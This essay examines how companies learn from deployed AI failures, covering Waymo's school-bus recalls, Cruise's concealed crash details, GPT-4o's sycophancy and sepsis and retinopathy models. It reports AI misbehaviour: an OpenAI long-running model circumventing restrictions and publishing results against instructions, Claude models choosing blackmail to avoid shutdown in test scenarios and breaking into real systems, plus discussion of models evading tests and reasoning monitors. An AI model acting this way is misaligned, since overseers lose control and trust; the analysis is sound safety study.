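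### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its stop arm out. In the fall of 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while the arm was still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, traces the problem to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what others on the road would do, and it could now classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and start it moving again.

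An update had made Waymo's cars worse in one situation. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, pointed out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a new fault of this kind undermines safety claims based on total mileage, because the earlier miles were driven with different software.

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus on September 22, and its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA learned of the problem from the news. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened NHTSA's investigation, cites a media report about a car in Atlanta and lists no reports from the manufacturer. The agency thought earlier cases were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

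Most of the public evidence came from Austin, where the school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras flag possible violations, the camera company's staff screen the footage, and the district's police decide whether to mail a ticket. Most of the drivers caught this way were human, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported more than 7,000 violations in total. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argued that many more of Waymo's violations had probably gone unseen where buses have no cameras.

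Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and November 17, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. On November 5, it assured Austin ISD that updates were in place. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated November 20, the district's lawyers counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after that assurance. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

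Some of those five cars may not yet have received the update, but the cameras recorded more violations by Waymo's cars on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12. The recall Waymo filed on December 10 made no difference, because it formally reported the update that the cars already had.

The update may have repaired only one of several faults. Waymo linked 12 tickets to the behavior described in its recall, fewer than the 19 passes the district had counted. The pass on January 12 had another cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal board that investigates transportation accidents, the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five human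 drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

Lawmakers often require human involvement as a safeguard, but here the human made the mistake. Repairs might include training remote workers better, showing them clearer images, or preventing them from overruling a car that has detected a stop arm. None of these would correct the fault that Waymo had found in October.

### Whether the fix held

The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the company believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse. The district could issue tickets but could not order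 a halt, because Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017.

In early December the district helped Waymo look for a repair by lending seven buses for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars. The district's transportation director said that two or three more violations followed.

"The Waymos were not learning," Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026). About 98% of the human drivers ticketed that semester didn't get a second ticket. The comparison is a little unfair, because one human driver encounters few school buses, while Waymo's software encounters every one the fleet does. But Kalra had argued that developers can use one car's mistake to improve every car, and the Waymos in Austin kept making these mistakes for months.

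In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) noted that the agency's total is confidential and that opening an inquiry is not a finding that the repair failed.

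The time after the repair was also much longer than the time before it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, when Waymo was driving some two million miles a week. If NHTSA's count runs up to the fall of 2026, it includes almost a year after the repair, during which the weekly mileage roughly doubled. If just over half of the incidents fell in that year, the rate per mile dropped by a factor of about eight. If 95% of them did, it more than doubled. (School holidays make both figures rougher still.)

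Waymo says it has received no citations since March. In November 2025 the Austin district was recording 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, it would have recorded about 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November 2026. If Waymo's statement is complete and the cameras are still running, the drop is far too large to be luck. But the district had already counted 19 of its roughly 25 violations by November 20, 2025. If NHTSA included those 19, and most of the incidents it counted still came after the repair, it must have found many that Austin never ticketed. A lack of citations in Austin therefore can't show that the problem is gone.

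Waymo handled another fault differently, by restricting where its cars drove. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. After six such events around Phoenix in April 2026, the company restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. Seven cars still entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it understood the causes. It began updating the software on June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25.

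Waymo gave up some freeway driving for about five weeks while it made the repair, and it kept learning from its driving on other streets, so a temporary restriction doesn't have to prevent a repair. The Austin school district had asked for a similar restriction, a halt during school hours. Waymo may have treated the two cases differently because it thought freeway construction zones were more dangerous or a school-hours halt would be more expensive.

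### What Cruise left out

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, failed at an earlier point. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. A law firm Cruise later hired to investigate found that the staff had meant to rely on a video of the crash to show what happened. Poor internet connections kept some officials from seeing all of the video, and the staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

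The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The company then stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a crash, and its chief executive left. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over the incomplete reports and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

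Cruise had a software remedy within about five weeks, so the concealment did far more damage to the company than the fault did. It also ended any learning from further driving. Kalra had warned in 2017 that a single crash could set off such a backlash. Cruise's example gives other companies a strong reason to be frank about crashes that investigators are bound to examine, but less reason to volunteer faults that nobody else is likely to find.

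### A chatbot too eager to please

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, and by OpenAI's account it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained how the update got through its checks. The usual tests looked good, and users in a small trial against the old version seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead.

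Users' approval had helped cause the fault as well as hide it. The update added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Wentworth had warned in 2022 that training on people's ratings removes the mistakes they notice and favors the ones they don't. In this case, many users noticed the flattery only when it became extreme.

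OpenAI acted quickly once the complaints spread. It changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI also changed how it approves releases. It said it would treat behavioral problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch even when other measurements look good, add sycophancy tests to the process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let volunteers try some updates early.

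The new tests seem to have helped. In the GPT-5 system card, released that August, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies in early live use were less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. In the company's later forecasting study, however, the rate of a related fault, encouraging emotional reliance, more than doubled between one release and the next.

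A handful of testers had sensed that something was wrong before the wide release, so OpenAI could have found the sycophancy without it. The small trial missed the fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, and a larger trial that measured the same thing would have missed it too. Asking independent readers whether the model gave good advice would probably have worked better. Wide release made the sycophancy impossible to ignore, which put pressure on the company to act on the testers' doubts after overruling them.

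### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI found serious failures in a model without a public release (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The model was built to work by itself for very long periods. The company let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it published results outside the company despite instructions to share them only internally.

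The tests had missed this partly because OpenAI had designed them for models that work over shorter periods. Many of its safeguards also judged one action at a time, but over a long session, actions that each look acceptable can add up to something the user would never have approved.

OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to keep following its instructions over long sessions, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that looks at the whole session and can pause it. To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards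 in the several weeks since.

By OpenAI's account, this is the most complete repair of the four. But OpenAI gave no figures for how often the model misbehaved before or after, and a few weeks without incident among a limited number of users can't rule out rare failures. The replay was also a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had built the safeguards with those incidents in mind. OpenAI also found that models which improved on the new tests behaved more safely in real use, which is better evidence, though it published no numbers for that either.

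OpenAI says the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment, and it did show that real use can reveal problems that tests miss. But the use was limited and monitored, and OpenAI could pause it, so the experience supports a pilot much more strongly than a wide release. A few staff can learn a lot about a model that takes hundreds of actions per session, because each session gives it many chances to fail. Releasing it to the public first would have exposed far more people to failures that a small group could find.

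Even though use of the model was limited, other people saw the results it had published and began using the method in their own work before OpenAI withdrew the results. That did no obvious harm. But while restoring an older version of a chatbot stops new bad answers within a day or so, nobody can take back what an agent has already sent out.

The case also depended on OpenAI's willingness to look, stop and publish. The AI Futures Project's complaint about internal use applies here, since outsiders learned about these failures only when OpenAI chose to describe them.

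### Who has to report

Companies now have some legal duties to report failures, but most apply only to serious harm. NHTSA requires operators of driverless cars to report certain crashes. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The child had minor injuries. The requirement doesn't cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, although such a near miss could help a company prevent a death.

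Manufacturers must also report a safety defect once they determine that one exists, so the first judgment is theirs. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo on November 24 whether it had stopped driving at the hours the district had named and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days later. It might have done so anyway, but a regulator can ask such questions only if someone has told it about the problem. To help regulators learn of such problems, California has let police issue a notice since July 2026 when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice on to the state.

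For language models, California's SB 53 has required large developers since January 2026 to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines since August 2026. Both laws target severe harm, so GPT-4o's flattery would probably not have counted under either without evidence that it had seriously hurt someone. Some of the long-running model's behavior is closer to what SB 53 covers. The law includes certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

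American rules require medical device manufacturers to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. A similar rule for driverless cars would have covered the school bus incidents.

Penalties can encourage repair or concealment, depending on who can see the failure. Austin's tickets were $300 each, about $7,500 for 25, and Waymo paid every one on time. Koopman has suggested something like the points on a human driver's license, so that repeated violations would force a company to stop driving in the situations where they occurred. That could work well where buses carry cameras, because the company can't hide what the cameras record. Where only the company can see a failure, heavy penalties for the failure itself give it a reason not to look. In those cases, regulators would do better to punish concealment severely and treat honest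 reports leniently. American aviation partly works this way, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation usually avoid a penalty.

Reports are also more useful when other companies can read them. Koopman's main argument for the NTSB's school bus investigation was that its recommendations would spread lessons that Waymo might otherwise keep to itself. But the investigation could take one to two years after the preliminary account, and Waymo might replace its software many times in that period. Nobody has to follow the recommendations, either.

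### How repairs can spoil the tests

Developers can overuse the practice of turning each incident into a new test, though it seems an obvious way to learn from failure. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* sets out a plan for catching AI systems whose goals have gone wrong. Developers would run many different checks on a model during and after training. When a check revealed a problem, they would look for its cause, return to an earlier stage of training, and try again until the model passed. They would then release the model gradually and keep monitoring it.

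The essay warns that each round of changes selects for models that pass the checks, and some of those models may have faults the checks can't detect. This can happen without any model planning it. If a developer keeps changing a model until the checks stop finding a fault, it may have fixed the fault or only moved it somewhere the checks don't cover.

This can happen even if the tests stay as good as ever. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tests catch nine out of ten bad models and pass every good one. If half of all training attempts produce a good model, about 9% of the models that pass will be bad. If only one attempt in ten produces a good model, about 47% of those that pass will be bad. A developer that has failed many times in a row has reason to think it is in the second situation, and should trust a pass less than it would have trusted one at the first attempt. If it has also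 been training the model on the tests, the tests will catch fewer than nine in ten bad models, and an even larger share of the models that pass will be bad.

How many rounds are safe depends on the quality and variety of the checks. The essay suggests that thousands of rounds might do little damage to a large set of excellent checks, while a handful could defeat a set of two or three. Its author expects systems of roughly human ability to be manageable in this way, but is much less confident about systems that reason far better than people, which might find ways past the checks that no human tester had imagined.

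OpenAI's repair of the long-running model involved one published round of this, so the new tests are probably still quite informative. A developer can also hold back some incidents for a final check, without using them to train the model or adjust safeguards. New failures in real use serve the same purpose, because nobody has yet adjusted the model to avoid them. This is a good reason to keep monitoring a system after release, however well it did in tests, but a weaker reason to hurry the release. A system that has learned to get past a developer's tests may also get past the developer's monitors, and by then its mistakes affect real people.

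## Whether lessons carry over to other places, roles and later systems

Austin's school bus cameras recorded most of the known violations by Waymo's cars, but the company's update went to every affected car, including those in cities where nobody had noticed a problem. A city that had kept robotaxis out until then would also benefit from the update if it admitted them later. Restrictions prevent little learning when lessons carry over this easily. But some lessons apply only where people learned them, and others stop applying when a new system replaces the old one, which makes early deployment less valuable.

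### Two medical systems away from home

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In Epic's own studies at three sites, its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Outside researchers, including a team led by Andrew Wong in 2021, found that the model did much worse. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, with differences between sites far too large to be chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that results in individual studies ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

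One likely cause was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so some of the model's warnings came too late to be useful. That fault would matter in any hospital, so one hospital could discover it for all the others.

In 2022, Epic released a rebuilt version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can fine-tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits at four health systems while the old version ran silently in the background. The new version did better than the old one at all four, but its results still varied among them.

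| Health system | AUROC | Score (out of 100) at which it catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The improved design carried over to all four, but the alarm settings didn't. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Copying from a similar hospital might not have helped much either. Michigan and Oregon are both large academic centers that treat complicated patients, yet Oregon's threshold was twice as high. (Part of the difference may come from the fine-tuning, since each site was running its own version.)

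More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model in August 2025, years after outsiders had published its weaknesses, so a lesson can be available to organizations long before they act on it.

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can cause blindness, ran into different problems in clinics. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). The problems included poor lighting, photographs the system couldn't grade, weak internet connections and extra travel for patients, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) concluded that even a very accurate system can make things worse if it doesn't suit the clinic.

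The system was still good at reading the photographs it accepted. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. It caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work, and raised about as many false alarms. That screening ended before Beede and colleagues published, so it doesn't show that anyone had fixed the problems they found.

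Google's system has since screened more than 600,000 patients in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 4,537 of them and found accuracy similar to that in earlier studies in other countries. Many of the researchers worked at Google. The system referred all 146 patients in the sample who had severe disease. By the rule of three, it could still be missing about 2% of such patients, or roughly 450 of the 22,000 severe cases expected among 600,000 people. It also rejected 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for human graders. It rejected nearly a third of photographs from patients over 60.

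Poor photographs were therefore a problem outside Thailand too. People who run clinics in a third country and read both studies will know to check their lighting and plan for older patients, but they will have to find out for themselves how many of their own photographs are too poor to use.

Changing the camera can hurt a model's performance more than moving it to another country. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) describes a different model, developed on hospital photographs of dilated eyes. When field workers in India went house to house with handheld cameras and didn't dilate pupils, the model detected only 62.7% of the cases that needed a specialist. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* (2023) reports that a model trained on handheld photographs from 20 Indian sites detected 93.9%. The second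 test was somewhat favorable to the model, because its photographs came from the same project as the training data. Still, the improvement seems to have depended on local photographs, which field workers can collect without anyone acting on an AI's advice.

### What a place has to find out for itself

These cases support the argument by CANAIRI, an international group, that hospitals should test medical AI on site before relying on it. McCradden and colleagues, who introduced the group, see the lack of local evidence as a major gap in how AI reaches patients. They favor silent trials, which can help a hospital choose alarm thresholds, see whether the system fits into staff routines, and check whether it works equally well for different groups of patients.

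A silent trial could have supplied every number in the sepsis table. It would also have revealed the bad lighting in Thailand, because nurses would still have taken the photographs. But it couldn't have shown how many patients would go to a specialist after the system referred them.

Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both versions of the sepsis model silently, but their hospitals already depended on the alerts. Places that haven't yet adopted such a system can still observe what happens without it, but a hospital loses that chance once it relies on one.

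The most direct way to measure the harm from a restriction would be to compare places that admitted a system early with places that admitted it later. If the late adopters had more failures per patient or per mile after admitting it, the delay probably harmed them. The sepsis and retinopathy studies don't allow this comparison, because every place they examined was already using the AI. They show how much places differ, but not what any of them would have lost by waiting.

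Waymo's record in Atlanta is weak evidence that most of what its cars learned elsewhere carried over. The company brought its driverless service there years after Phoenix, and its cars have had 86% fewer injury crashes in Atlanta than human drivers, compared with 82% fewer across all five areas. But Waymo chose Atlanta, and a snowy city would be a harder test.

### What a permitted job teaches about a barred one

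Illinois lets AI take a therapist's notes but not talk to the client. A developer can learn something about therapy from note-taking. If the system invents a medication when it summarizes a session, it might also invent one when giving advice. Clinics can find out whether it keeps records private and whether therapists check what it writes. But no client replies to it, so developers can't learn from note-taking how the system would respond to someone who becomes more desperate as the conversation goes on.

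Developers can learn from a low-stakes job about the failures it shares with a high-stakes one. In Utah, renewing prescriptions and writing first prescriptions both require an AI to ask about allergies and other medicines, so a good record on renewals is relevant to first prescriptions. But when a patient asks for a renewal, someone has already made the diagnosis, so an AI could renew a million prescriptions correctly and still be bad at telling acne from another rash.

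Higher stakes also attract different people. If Doctronic's chatbot could renew opioids, some people would spend weeks learning how to fool it, and its record with blood pressure pills would be very weak evidence of how well it resists their attempts.

The best evidence on transfer between roles comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the company's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly as agents, meaning systems that use tools and act with little supervision. In a scenario set at a fictional company, for instance, a model might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. That training had been enough while people mainly used the models for chatting, but it didn't carry over well to working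 as an agent.

Years of safe conversation would therefore have been poor evidence that the models were ready for more independent work. But the researchers discovered the problem in invented scenarios, so nobody had to give Claude a job with real power over an engineer to find it.

The researchers also partly closed the gap without training the model in the new role. They took existing chat exercises in which someone asks for harmful help and added descriptions of tools irrelevant to the request. Including these modified exercises in training made the models improve somewhat faster on the agent tests. A developer barred from a role might similarly make more progress by varying its training than by collecting more of the same permitted work.

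### When a new model replaces the old one

In arguing for iterative deployment, OpenAI assumes that lessons from one model help with the next. Kutasov and colleagues tested which kinds of safety training carry over to unfamiliar situations, which is close to what a developer needs to know before replacing a model. They gave a Claude model different sets of extra training and measured how often, in fictional dilemmas, it then chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

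| Extra training | Amount | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas like the test | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more of the AI's ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

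Examples of good behavior helped little, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that included reasons worked much better. The advice to users was the most efficient, although the AI in those conversations had no dilemma of its own and no tools. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers did not have Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, misbehavior was 19%.

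The difference was larger outside the test. Training on dilemmas like the test didn't reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, while the model trained on giving advice did best on a broader audit. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods.

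If a developer responds to a failure report from real use by training the model on that incident and close variants, the training may fix only one symptom, and the repair may be of little use when people give the next model different work. Working out why the behavior was wrong takes more effort but seems to produce a more general repair.

Anthropic has used these methods on every model since Opus 4.5 and reports improvement each time. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the methods may become less effective as models grow more capable, and that other companies may get different results. OpenAI did get different results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which describes training a model on documents about AIs behaving well or badly, before the final stages of its training. The effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length, and they didn't extend to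 realistic tests of chats and agents. Anthropic had found that the benefits of training on similar documents survived later training. The companies used different models and documents, so both results may be right, but developers can't assume that a method this dependent on the details will work on the next model.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic than his colleagues at Anthropic were seven months earlier. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment about the field, not an experimental result, but he leads a team that investigates why Claude misbehaves, and he had seen several more models by then.

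*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers partial evidence that repairs last. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours. The evidence is only partial because a larger model isn't necessarily a new kind of model.

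Even so, it changes the value of early deployment. Each agent trained its model for only about half an hour per attempt. If developers can find new repairs with so little training, it matters less that old ones stop working. They still need to know that a failure exists and have a way to measure it, and real use can provide both. A good test for sycophancy can remain useful long after the model that prompted it is retired, as long as developers don't train on it.

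### Lessons that don't depend on the model

Some lessons concern the people and equipment around a model. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured and connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and a similar one partly to poor operational security. The company also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

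Checking that a test environment is closed off will be useful with any future model. The faults in the models are harder to get rid of. Anthropic had described both of them in reports on earlier models, but they still persisted.

Procedures for reporting failures and undoing releases should also remain fairly useful for later systems. California's reporting deadlines apply whichever model causes an incident, and a company that has practiced restoring an old version will be quicker the next time. The monitor that OpenAI added to review whole sessions of its long-running model should be useful for later agents.

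But monitoring methods can become less useful as models change. Developers catch a good deal of misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. A company that had spent years improving this kind of monitoring might have to replace much of it. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity instead.

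The longest-lasting benefit of early use may therefore be practice for the people who supervise it. If Illinois admitted AI therapists after ten years, today's chatbots would no longer be in use, and most of what other states had learned about their particular faults would no longer apply. Illinois could quickly copy another state's reporting rules, but its officials would still have no experience of deciding whether a worrying transcript was an isolated mistake or a reason to shut a service down. They could get some of that experience from a small pilot, without opening the whole profession to AI.

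### If every place waits for the others

A state that bans AI can learn from states that allow it, but those states might prefer to wait too. Economists call this free riding. Suppose ten similar states are each considering a pilot. The state that ran it would bear 10 units of expected harm and staff time, and each of the ten would get information worth 3 units. No state would run the pilot for the information alone, because it would lose 10 units to gain 3. If all of them wait, they miss out on information worth 30 units in total, three times the burden of producing it. Acemoglu and Lensman's model doesn't have this problem, because in it learning continues even if nobody adopts the technology.

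Going first also has its own benefits. If early use brought the pilot state another 8 units, for example through shorter waits for prescriptions, the state would come out ahead at 11 to 10 and wouldn't need the others' help. Companies also look for places that will accept them, as Doctronic did in Utah. Seven states ban AI therapy chatbots, and robotaxis already operate in several cities, so a complete standstill looks unlikely for either. A standstill is more plausible where a service makes little money or where a single national rule covers everyone.

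A more likely problem is that one place goes first and the others learn little from it. Waymo did not share its findings from New York, and the EU's exit reports stay private unless both sides agree to publish. Brant and colleagues believed theirs was the first large study of how an approved AI device for eye disease performed after release. They urged other companies to publish such results but acknowledged that collecting them is expensive. If the first place to admit a system also requires the fewest reports, its residents take the risk without anyone learning much from it.

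States that wait could fund independent evaluators in the state that goes first. States could also agree to take turns, with one testing AI for prescriptions and another testing it for therapy. The EU already lets member states run a regulatory sandbox jointly. Sharing the burden would also be fairer to the people in the pilot, though it wouldn't make up for an injury to any of them.

A place that restricts deployment can free ride on lessons from elsewhere only if they apply to its own conditions. Driving in San Francisco can't prepare Waymo's cars for snow, so New York needs either a snowy city to allow them first or some testing of its own.
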